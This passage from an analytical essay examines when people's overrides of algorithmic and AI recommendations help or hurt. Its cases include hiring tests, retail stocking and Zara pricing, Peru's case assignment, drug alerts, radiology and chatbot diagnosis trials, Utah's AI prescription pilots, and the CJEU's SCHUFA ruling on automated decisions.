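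The caseworkers who beat the algorithm on the first test overrode it less often than the others and left more people to search alone. They were no more experienced or better paid than the others. Their clients also did better overall, but this is partly due to how the caseworkers were compared, because most clients were searching alone and those clients' results determined which caseworkers counted as better.

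In April 2023 the service replaced the algorithm with one that classifies 74.9% of outcomes correctly. It also stopped requiring the committee's approval for overrides and began showing caseworkers which facts mattered most to each prediction. This may help them notice when a prediction doesn't account for something relevant. But a more accurate model also leaves fewer mistakes to correct, and caseworkers now have more freedom to override it.

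## Managers who overrule hiring tests and stock systems

Companies use predictions to decide whom to hire, what to stock and how much to charge. The results of overriding them usually show up later in staff turnover or profit, so they are often easier to assess than the results of a judge's decision to jail someone. The strongest business evidence for limiting managers' discretion comes from hiring, but experiments with stock systems and a trial in a Peruvian agency show that some discretion is worth keeping.

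### A hiring test at 15 companies

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that hire people for simple service work, similar to data entry, marking standardised tests or answering calls. Turnover in these jobs is expensive because the companies paid for training that could take several weeks, and the median worker stayed only 99 days.

The companies introduced an online test of applicants' skills, personality and fit for the job. The firm that sold the test had compared earlier workers' answers with their later performance, and its algorithm rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The companies encouraged recruiters to consider the rating but let them hire anyone they chose.

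Offices adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. The test lengthened the average worker's time in the job by about 25% and raised the share who stayed at least a year by 7.5 percentage points.

Hoffman and colleagues grouped applicants into pools, each containing everyone whom one recruiter was considering for one office in one month. They counted an exception for every pair of applicants in a pool where the recruiter hired the lower-rated one and not the other. They then divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible in that pool, so that recruiters would not appear to make more exceptions merely because of who applied.

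Suppose five greens, three yellows and two reds apply for three jobs. The recruiter hires two greens and a yellow. The yellow was hired over three greens, which counts as three exceptions. Hiring both reds and a yellow would produce the most exceptions. Each red would be hired over five greens and two yellows, and the yellow over five greens, making 2 × 7 + 5 = 19. The recruiter's exception rate is therefore 3 / 19, or 16%. If she had hired a red instead of the yellow, the red would have been hired over three greens and three yellows, and the rate would have been 6 / 19, or 32%.

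The average exception rate was 22%. Recruiters whose rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) above average hired workers who stayed about 6% less time. The test lengthened tenure by about 26% in an office with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% in an office one standard deviation above average.

### Poor judgement or private information

A recruiter who makes many exceptions may know a lot about the applicants or may be judging them badly. Hoffman and colleagues represent the recruiter's view of an applicant as

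(1 − k)a + kb.

Here a is the applicant's value to the company, which the recruiter can only estimate from the test, the CV and the interview. The term b covers anything else that appeals to the recruiter, such as a shared hobby or a mistaken first impression, and k is the weight the recruiter gives to b.

Recruiters may make more exceptions because they have useful private information about applicants, which improves hiring, or because they are biased or mistaken, which worsens it. If they made exceptions only when an interview had told them something useful, the recruiters who made more exceptions should have hired people who stayed longer. Their hires left sooner, so bias or mistakes seem to have outweighed the private information.

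The researchers also checked some individual exceptions by comparing applicants whom recruiters passed over one month and hired later with the lower-rated applicants hired ahead of them. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed 4% longer than the yellow, though this estimate is imprecise. When the recruiter had chosen a red, passed-over yellows stayed 12% longer than the red, and passed-over greens stayed 14% longer.

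The data include hires but not job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be yellow applicants who were hired only because every green applicant turned the job down. The results were similar in pools with at least as many greens as jobs, where this is less likely. Exception rates were also not randomly assigned, so recruiters who made more exceptions may have differed in other ways the researchers could not measure.

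Tenure is also an incomplete measure of a good hire, because a slow worker with no other options may stay for years. The companies recorded output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and recruiters who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, so they probably weren't giving up tenure to get faster workers. But among the people hired, greens were no more productive than reds, so the test seems to have predicted who would stay but not who would work quickly.

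The study compares recruiters who made more exceptions with recruiters who made fewer, so it doesn't show that a company should ban exceptions. Some individual exceptions were probably right. Hoffman and colleagues cite theoretical work by Frankel in which a company sometimes does best by capping the number of exceptions. They also warn that their result may not apply to skilled or complex jobs, where an interview may reveal more. The recruiters in the study rarely supervised the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

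### Merchants at an auto-parts retailer

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested overrides in a randomised experiment with a retailer of replacement car parts. The retailer's system recommended removing certain parts from certain stores, and employees called merchants could overrule it and keep them. For each of about 4,400 parts, the retailer followed the system in a random 15% of the stores and the merchant's decision in the rest.

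*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) found that the merchants' overrides reduced profit by 5.77% overall. Overrides raised profit on products whose sales were still growing but lowered it on mature and declining ones. A part for a recent car model may sell slowly now but faster as those cars age, and a merchant can foresee this better than a system that relies on past sales. The merchant probably has little to add to the system's prediction for an old part.

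*Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025) reports a later experiment that gave merchants a different kind of control. At a spare-parts chain, an inventory algorithm calculated stock levels from a demand forecast. The algorithm used the forecast unchanged for some products, but for others, merchants could change it first. Letting them do so raised profit by 4.92% on average.

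A merchant's change improves a single forecast only if it goes in the right direction and isn't too large. If the algorithm predicts sales of 100 and the true figure is 80, a cut of less than 40 brings the forecast closer to the truth. A cut of 50 makes it worse, and so does any increase. Across many products, let e be the algorithm's error and c the merchant's change. The variance of the error then changes by

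var(c) + 2cov(e, c).

The first term is always positive, because every round of changes adds some noise. The covariance is negative when merchants tend to cut forecasts that are too high and raise those that are too low. Merchants therefore need some skill just to avoid doing harm, as staff do when they override yes-or-no predictions. In this experiment, the first term added 2,361 to the variance and the second removed 4,130, so the variance fell by about 1,770.

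Kesavan and colleagues found that merchants showed most of this skill with growing products. Merchants' changes cut the average squared error for these products by about 60% but made almost no difference for established products, even though merchants changed about 80% of those products' forecasts. The top fifth of products by gross margin accounted for 97% of the total gain in profit, while the changes reduced profit in some low-margin groups. Merchants may have taken more care where more money was at stake.

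The two experiments involved different decisions, so they can't show why the average effect was negative in one and positive in the other. One possible reason is that merchants in the later experiment gave only their view of demand and left the rest to the algorithm. Meehl's case-file readers likewise did better when a formula combined their ratings than when they made the overall prediction themselves.

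### Clearance prices at Zara

The fashion chain Zara cuts its prices every week during end-of-season sales. In each country, one manager sets the prices with the help of a small committee. In 2008 Zara tested software that forecast demand and recommended the prices that would bring in the most revenue. Clearance revenue in the two test countries rose by 5.8%. Zara gradually introduced the software elsewhere. It left the final decision to the country managers, whose bonuses rose with revenue, and expected them to follow the recommendations voluntarily.

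In *Believing in Analytics*, Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca (2023) examined how often Zara's managers followed price recommendations from software during the winter 2010 sales. Managers followed 61% of the recommendations in countries where Zara owned the stores and 46% in countries where a franchise company ran them. When they departed from a recommendation, they usually charged less. The software's median recommended price cut in a given week was zero, while the managers' median cut was about 20%.

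Before the software was introduced, managers cut a price if the stock seemed likely to outlast the sale, which can lose money. If a shop could sell 70 coats at €30 or all 100 at €20, it would take in €2,100 at the higher price and €2,000 at the lower one, so it would do better to leave 30 coats unsold. Managers apparently kept this habit after the software arrived, since each extra week that the stock was likely to last raised the chance of an override by about one percentage point.

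Managers had also simplified their work by putting groups of products under a single price. At Zara's own stores, each additional price to set raised the chance of an override by 2.6 percentage points. Franchise managers overrode slightly less when they had more prices to set, perhaps because they were glad to leave the complicated cases to the software.

Zara tried to change this but, unlike naviHealth with its predicted stays, did not set a target for following the recommendations. In summer 2011 it began showing managers their clearance revenue as a share of what their initial stock would have brought in at full price. This made no clear difference. In summer 2012 it added each manager's own figure from the same week a year earlier. The rate at which franchise managers followed the recommendations then rose by about 9.5 percentage points relative to the rate among managers of Zara's own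 stores. A manager may not know whether 45 is a good figure, but can easily tell that it is worse than last year's 50.

Every country got the new screen at once, without randomisation, so something else that affected franchises in 2012 could explain part of the rise. The managers who had followed the software least changed their behaviour the most, while those who had followed it most began to follow it less. Some of that may be regression to the mean.

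Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca did not measure whether each override gained or lost revenue. The argument that many were mistakes relies on the 2008 test and on how closely the overrides matched the old habit. By winter 2013, both revenue and the share of recommendations that managers followed had risen overall.

### An algorithm in place of managers in Peru

Peru's environmental enforcement agency went further than Zara and stopped letting some of its managers choose which legal analyst got which case. The analysts work out whether companies have broken environmental rules and propose fines. Once the agency brings charges, it has nine months, or 12 with an extension, to finish the case before it lapses. Managers had always assigned the cases, but in 2023, with a large backlog, the agency built an algorithm to do it.

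The algorithm shuffled the cases in each economic sector and divided them evenly among that sector's analysts. It then selected and scheduled the cases each analyst had time for, giving priority to those close to their legal deadline. After repeating this for 100 different shuffles, it kept the schedule with the most cases due to finish by the end of the year. It estimated how long a case would take from its sector and complexity, regardless of who was handling it.

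*Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 95 analysts and 1,405 cases. Managers assigned cases to 39 of the analysts, and an algorithm assigned cases to the other 56. By the end of December 2023, analysts had finished 44.1% of the cases in the managers' group and 37.8% in the algorithm's. The algorithm lowered timely completion by about 5 percentage points after adjustment for differences in cases and analysts between the groups. The researchers detected no effect on fines or appeals, so analysts in the managers' group do not seem to have worked faster by doing worse work.

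The evidence for the 5-point drop is fairly weak. The difference is not statistically significant without the adjustments. With them, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the algorithm made no difference. The agency also dropped nine analysts' lists of cases before the trial began, seven of them from the managers' group. And managers had fewer analysts than usual to assign cases to, so they may have chosen more carefully.

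Managers may have known which analysts wrote well, knew a sector's case law or stayed reliable under pressure, none of which was in the agency's records. The trial could not measure this knowledge directly, but it found that managers gave harder cases to more experienced analysts. In the managers' group, an experienced analyst's case was 15 percentage points more likely to be complex than a less experienced analyst's. In the algorithm's group, the difference was 3 points and not statistically significant. The algorithm lowered timely completion by nearly 10 points on complex cases and about 1 point on simple ones, though the difference between these two effects is only borderline significant.

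Some of the managers' advantage, however, came from information the agency also had. Each analyst's years of experience were on file, and an algorithm designed to use them might have recovered part of the loss. Some of the managers' other knowledge would be much harder to record. The algorithm also drew up its lists before the agency had hired 34 of the analysts, so it could not have matched those people to suitable cases even with better data.

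The software also suggested a completion date for each case, and the agency showed analysts the dates for some cases chosen at random. Analysts were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish a case on time when they could see its date. The benefit appeared mainly in the managers' group, although the difference between the groups was not statistically clear. Part of the benefit may have come from analysts moving cases with visible dates ahead of the others, not from getting more done. Ferreira and Cermeño León did not test a system in which the algorithm proposes assignments and managers can override them, which might combine what managers know with how the algorithm prioritizes deadlines.

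### Where overrides added value

Scarce data is the clearest reason to let managers override a model. In FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*, Jen Choi and three other accounting researchers describe their study of another set of stocking decisions at an auto-parts retailer. In one product category, managers overrode 48% of the recommendations. Overrides they probably shouldn't have made were 38% of all decisions, so only about a fifth of the overrides were right. But managers improved decisions about new products, for which the model had little sales history.

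Their overrides also helped when demand was volatile. Models often adjust slowly to new conditions because they learn from past sales, while a manager can react to a change as soon as she hears of it. The Swedish caseworkers had a similar advantage when a jobseeker was about to start work.

Managers at the auto-parts retailer overrode the stock system only slightly more often for new parts than for older ones. The odds of an override were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, a difference of about two percentage points at an override rate of about 48%. A company in this position could let managers override freely on new products and require a reason for established ones.

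Managers may also have a goal that the model doesn't account for, but this justifies an override only if the organisation shares the goal. Some of the retailer's stores belonged to independent owners, who worried more about cash and often wanted to hold less stock. When managers overrode the model for these stores, they reduced the stock 37% of the time, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. FM magazine reports that this led to worse decisions because many of the parts they left out would probably have sold, though an owner short of cash might reasonably have preferred to hold less stock anyway.

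*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* examined a supermarket chain whose ordering system was designed to minimise costs. Store managers consistently brought some of its orders forward. They may do this when their own incentives differ from the system's goal, or when they think the system is missing something. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca cite this among several studies in which researchers improved an algorithm after finding out why its users departed from it. Managers no longer need to override a system to correct for a cost once the system accounts for it.

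## Doctors and AI advice

Doctors dismiss most of the safety warnings that appear when they prescribe a drug. Yet in a 2025 trial, deliberately wrong advice from a chatbot made doctors markedly less accurate, although they were free to ignore it. The difference probably depends more on the kind of advice, and the effort needed to follow or reject it, than on doctors' general attitude to computers.

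### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders a drug, software checks the order against the patient's record and shows an alert if, for example, the patient is allergic to the drug, the dose looks too high, or the drug interacts badly with another one. Most alerts come from fixed rules, not predictions, but they work like recommendations. The doctor can usually override an alert by clicking past it or choosing a reason such as "will monitor".

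*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of the alerts overall, and between 55.4% and 95.7% in individual studies. A smaller review, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found an average override rate of 90%. The hospital records in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* contain 850,672 medication alerts from 2023, about 2,300 a day, and staff overrode 98% of them.

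The usual explanation is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many alerts, or too many irrelevant ones, start to dismiss them without considering whether each one matters. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also miss the warnings that could prevent harm.

It is hard to tell whether fatigue is the cause. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found that only one of 22 systematic reviews defined a measure of alert fatigue, and that measure was the number of alerts. They argue that fatigued doctors would dismiss all kinds of alert at similarly high rates. If doctors mishandle mainly the interaction alerts, they may be misjudging the danger, or the alerts may explain it badly. In that case, showing fewer alerts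 would do little good. The 2024 review found that override rates stayed high even where hospitals had greatly reduced the number of alerts.

A high override rate does no harm if the alerts are mostly irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies in which pharmacists or doctors checked overrides against guidelines and patients' charts. The share of overrides they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. It was at least 63.4% for allergy alerts but ranged from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, so the wide range probably reflects differences in the alerts, the hospitals and the criteria.

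*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts, but clinicians still overrode about 60% of the 24,849 that remained. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 clinicians who overrode most often, and judged 68.2% appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

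Being right 68% of the time is good enough if both kinds of error are equally bad, but 80% is required if missing a dangerous interaction is four times as bad as changing a safe prescription. The comparison is rough, because reviewers may call an override appropriate when the doctor plans to monitor a real risk. Only five of the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed measured patient outcomes.

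### Radiologists and a more accurate model

Radiologists in one experiment took an AI model's predictions into account, but on average they became no more accurate. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw some X-rays alone and others with the model's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, which the model did not use. Accuracy was measured as agreement with the diagnoses of five experienced chest specialists.

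The model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a patient with a condition gets a higher estimate than a patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5, and the model scored 0.85. A statistical combination of its predictions with the radiologists' own estimates scored 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the model lacked.

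When radiologists saw the AI model's predictions, their own estimates moved about 18% closer to the model's but did not become significantly more accurate, whereas seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The predictions improved accuracy when the model gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced it when the probability was intermediate. They also made radiologists who were unsure more accurate, but made those who were already confident that the condition was absent less accurate.

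Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the model too little weight relative to their own view, and they treated its prediction as independent evidence even though it came from the same X-ray. They represent a radiologist's final judgement as

log(final odds) = b × log(AI factor) + d × log(own odds).

The odds are the chance that the condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent. The AI factor is the number by which the radiologist thinks the prediction should multiply those odds. An ideal radiologist has b = d = 1 and counts only the information in the prediction that she doesn't already have.

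Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 10% (odds of 1 to 9), a model predicts 40%, and 20% of all patients have the condition. Taken alone, the model's prediction multiplies the odds by (0.4/0.6) / (0.2/0.8), or about 2.7. But the radiologist's estimate already draws on the same X-ray, so perhaps the prediction should multiply her odds by only 1.1, raising her estimate to 11%. If she forgets this overlap and gives the prediction full weight, she ends up at 23%. If she forgets the overlap but gives the prediction half weight (b = 0.5), she ends up at 15%, so she moves too far towards the model even though she underweights it.

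Lack of effort probably doesn't explain the result, since bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference and the participants did about as well as the Stanford radiologists who originally read the X-rays. However, the model dates from 2019, and a much stronger one might produce a gain even if radiologists made the same mistakes. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes another experiment in which people gave AI advice too little weight.

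Experience did not clearly protect radiologists from these mistakes. A later analysis of the same data found that neither radiologists' characteristics nor their accuracy without AI predicted who would benefit from it. Specialist training may matter more. *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024) found that doctors from other specialties relied more on the AI than radiologists did and were more vulnerable to its errors.

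Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to a radiologist alone or to the model alone. One of them, Pranav Rajpurkar, also argued for separate roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence," Rajpurkar said in a press release from RSNA (2025), the radiologists' society that published the editorial.

Radiologists may also change how they treat a model as they get used to it. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's positive findings and 97% of its negative ones. They rejected 30% of the positive findings at first but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists still rejected half, while others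 accepted nearly all.

The fall could mean that radiologists learned the AI was usually right or that they stopped checking it so carefully. Follow-up scans provide only partial evidence. After radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, both radiologists and the AI found no clot in 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses may have been wrong, but treatment may also have dissolved some clots.

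### Wrong advice from a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictional cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). One group received only correct suggestions. The researchers inserted serious errors into the other group's suggestions for three of the six cases.

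Physicians who received some wrong advice averaged 73.3% for diagnostic accuracy, compared with 84.9% for the others, according to the medical newsletter AI-Rx. Their accuracy in naming the most likely diagnosis was 18.3 percentage points lower. AI-Rx also reports the main effect as 14 points, not the 11.6-point difference between the averages, probably because the researchers adjusted for differences between participants or cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, accuracy on those cases fell by an average of about 23 points. That is a large effect for optional advice, particularly since NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT.

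Both groups had access to the chatbot, so the trial does not show that the doctors would have done better without it. It also does not show that the course was useless, because there was no untrained group. A current model would also be wrong in far fewer than half of the cases. But rarer errors may be harder to catch, since a doctor who has seen 50 good answers has less reason to check the next one.

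*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, describes the goal as matching scrutiny to the accuracy of the advice. Doctors can do this fairly easily with drug alerts, because they soon learn that many are irrelevant. It is much harder with a chatbot, because its wrong answers can sound as plausible as its right ones.

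The two kinds of advice also differ in how much work it takes to override them. A doctor can dismiss a drug alert with a click but may have to find another drug if she accepts it. Accepting a chatbot's diagnosis is quick, while rejecting it means working through the case again. A busy doctor who always did what was easiest would ignore the alerts and follow the chatbot.

### Colonoscopies after doctors got used to AI

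Relying on AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the live video. In August 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI after they had begun using it.

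HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills* reports on a study that compared 795 colonoscopies from before centres introduced AI with 648 from afterwards, all performed without AI assistance. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 patients.

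Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and Romańczyk, who had expected a small effect at most, told GI & Hepatology News that the fall pointed to "a genuine change in behavior".

The before-and-after design allows other explanations. The two periods involved different patients, and fewer of those in the second may have had adenomas. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, and the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower after the centres introduced AI, but the patients may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have been busier, or those with lower detection rates may have performed more of the later examinations. Without a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, it is hard to tell whether detection would have fallen anyway.

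Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. They may have become used to waiting for the software to mark a growth, and so searched less carefully without it. Doctors could probably correct a lapse of attention faster than a loss of skill. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to follow the same doctors after they stopped using AI.

The study needs replication, ideally by introducing AI at randomly chosen centres and comparing them with centres still waiting for it. The Decoder notes that the study covered one AI system and only highly experienced doctors. Trainees who have never worked without AI might do worse, or might learn faster with its help. A similar question arose at the Allegheny hotline, where junior screeners could still catch some faulty scores, but they had experienced colleagues around them.

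The before-and-after comparison covers only colonoscopies without AI, so it does not show whether patients were worse off overall. In the same study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 colonoscopies with AI, a higher rate than without it in the second period but lower than before the centres introduced it. These groups of patients may have differed too, so the figures don't show how much the AI helped. Worse detection without AI would matter most when the system fails, or when the doctor is supposed to notice what it has missed. The experts quoted by The Decoder recommend monitoring doctors' performance and having them practise regularly without AI.

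### When the model is better than the reviewer

Human review is harder to justify when the reviewer is much less accurate than the model. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* on MAI-DxO, an AI system that diagnoses patients step by step. It simulates a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and choose which questions to ask and tests to order. Generalist physicians also worked through simulated cases step by step.

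| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These figures come from Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The physicians could use textbooks and the internet, which made the comparison fairer than Microsoft's 2025 version. The 21 doctors in the 2025 comparison had no search engines, textbooks or colleagues and got 19.9% of the hard cases right, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*.

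According to the Korean news site iNews24 (2026), TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases in a real hospital. This makes the 36% figure a weaker measure of what hospitals can do. The objection applies less to the emergency cases, where generalists often make the first diagnosis and the gap was still 33 points.

The simulation also omits much of a doctor's work. A written case already contains somebody's observations of the patient, whereas a doctor has to notice that a patient looks ill or is leaving something out. Published cases tend to have definite, interesting answers, so they are a poor way to check whether a system would order needless tests for people who would recover on their own. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients' health.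 Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Microsoft compared doctors with the AI, not doctors who reviewed the AI's answers, so the study does not directly measure what review adds. A small extension of the earlier arithmetic shows what a reviewer would have to do. With more than two possible diagnoses, the doctor and the model can both be wrong. If doctors override a share r of cases, and in those cases they are right a share p of the time and the model a share q, accuracy changes by

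r(p − q).

Suppose a doctor overrides a model's diagnosis in 20 of 100 cases. The doctor is right in six of those cases, the model is right in ten, and both are wrong in four. The overrides produce four fewer correct diagnoses than the model alone, even though the model is wrong in half of the cases the doctor overrides.

A doctor who diagnoses less accurately than the model can still be a useful reviewer. Checking whether a diagnosis fits a patient may be easier than thinking of it, and the doctor may have information that the model lacks, such as a symptom that nobody entered in the record. Review would then work best if doctors changed a diagnosis only when they could name the missing fact. The radiology experiment suggests that they would find this difficult, because people often combine a model's prediction and their own information badly.

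### Utah's acne prescriptions

On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the steps by which oversight loosens. The last column below, which is not part of the pilot's published rules, gives the evidence that would justify each step.

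| Patients | What a physician does | Evidence that would justify the step |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | Good results on past cases, including people who should not get a prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | Few errors among the first 100, none of them serious |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | A low error rate across all 500, and a sample large enough to reveal a rise |

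In the first step, the physician can stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient. After that, the AI's decision is in effect binding when the AI issues the prescription, and the physician can only correct it later. This is easier to defend for a skin cream than for a heart drug, but the cream could still harm a patient who has an allergy, is pregnant, or has a different skin disease that it makes worse.

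One hundred patients is a small sample for finding rare errors. If the AI makes a serious error in a share e of cases, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when e is roughly 3/n. Seeing no serious errors in 100 patients is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 3%, and seeing none in 500 with a rate of about 0.6%.

The physicians' approvals are also weaker evidence if they see the AI's choice before making their own. The Pakistani trial suggests that they would accept some wrong answers. For a better test, physicians could assess some of the patients first without seeing the AI's decision, and independent dermatologists could settle the disagreements. Nolla could also slip a few deliberately wrong prescriptions into the queue, as the researchers did in Pakistan, to measure how many the reviewers catch. (These prescriptions should obviously never reach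 a pharmacy.)

A small weekly sample could also miss a rise in errors. Suppose a software update raises the rate of serious errors to 2%. A random sample of 20 prescriptions would include at least one error in only about a third of weeks, although the chance rises to 80% over four weeks. The physician would still have to recognise the error, and one error might not show that the rate had changed. The state would also need a rule for when to return to closer review.

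In a similar pilot, Utah already lets an AI from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions. According to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and then a random sample of about 10%. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* instead describes immediate review for the first 250 patients and later review for the next 1,000.

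Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic's AI generally agreed with physicians in the pilot's first five months. But the sample was small and the physicians worked for Doctronic, so the state has begun an independent review. Nolla's acne pilot needs stronger evidence than this because its AI has to decide whether a patient has acne, whereas Doctronic's AI renews a treatment that a doctor has already chosen.

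## What the law counts as a human decision

Several laws restrict decisions that a computer makes alone, or give people extra rights when it does. An organisation can escape these rules by having an employee make the final decision. But if the employee nearly always follows the computer's score, it is debatable whether the decision was the employee's or the computer's. The EU's highest court addressed this question in December 2023, in a case about credit scores.

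### The SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene.

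SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit information to banks and other businesses. It uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to estimate how likely someone is to repay a loan. According to *Case C‑634/21* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she believed was wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. The regulator in the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the CJEU.

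Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody disputed that software alone had produced the score. SCHUFA told OQ, in effect, that the score was not a decision because the bank decided whether to lend. The CJEU ruled that "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. The effects were significant too, because the German court had found that a low score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

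The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in people's rights. Someone subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, any duty to provide this information would fall on the bank, which generally wouldn't have it, rather than on SCHUFA, which would.

Bank staff may have had full authority to approve OQ's loan, but the CJEU looked at what banks usually did with a low score. A score that is officially advisory can therefore count as an automated decision if lenders treat it as close to binding.

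SCHUFA can still produce credit scores after the ruling, but it needs one of the three exceptions when lenders rely on them this heavily. The contract exception fits poorly, because the applicant's contract would be with the bank. A German statute regulates how companies use scores, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that the statute authorised anyone to produce them. The CJEU left that question to the German court.

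### Proving that lenders rely on a score

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site about constitutional law, points out that the outcome depended on a factual finding about the banks. A court with different evidence could reach a different conclusion about the same score. The CJEU did not set a percentage that would count as drawing strongly on a score or explain how to measure reliance.

The most direct evidence is the rate of low-side overrides, which is how often lenders approve people whose scores are too low. High-side overrides, in which lenders reject people with good scores, matter less here because a bank may make many of them after careful human review and still reject everyone with a bad score on the score alone.

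A low override rate doesn't prove that loan officers rely on the score, because they might have refused the same people without it. Wisconsin's bail commissioners, for example, would have made most of the same decisions without their tool.

Comparing applicants just below and just above a cut-off, as economists did with the 620 credit score, helps to show how much the cut-off itself affects decisions. Suppose a bank refuses 96% of applicants just below its cut-off and 40% of those just above. The two groups carry almost the same risk, so the cut-off must account for most of the refusals just below it. If the bank instead refuses 94% of those just above, the cut-off has very little effect, although staff could still be giving the score a lot of weight in a more gradual way.

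If a lender discovers that some scores were wrong, a court can also check whether staff had noticed anything odd about those applications, as Allegheny's screeners apparently did with their faulty tool. Office records could show how long staff spend on a low-scoring application, what steps they must complete in the software before approving one, and whether managers count exceptions.

A rejected applicant has none of this evidence because she sees only her own refusal. Article 22 would give her little protection if she had to prove by herself that the organisation relied on the prediction. But the GDPR requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and a regulator or court can demand their records, much as the judge in the *Lokken* case ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its staff evaluations.

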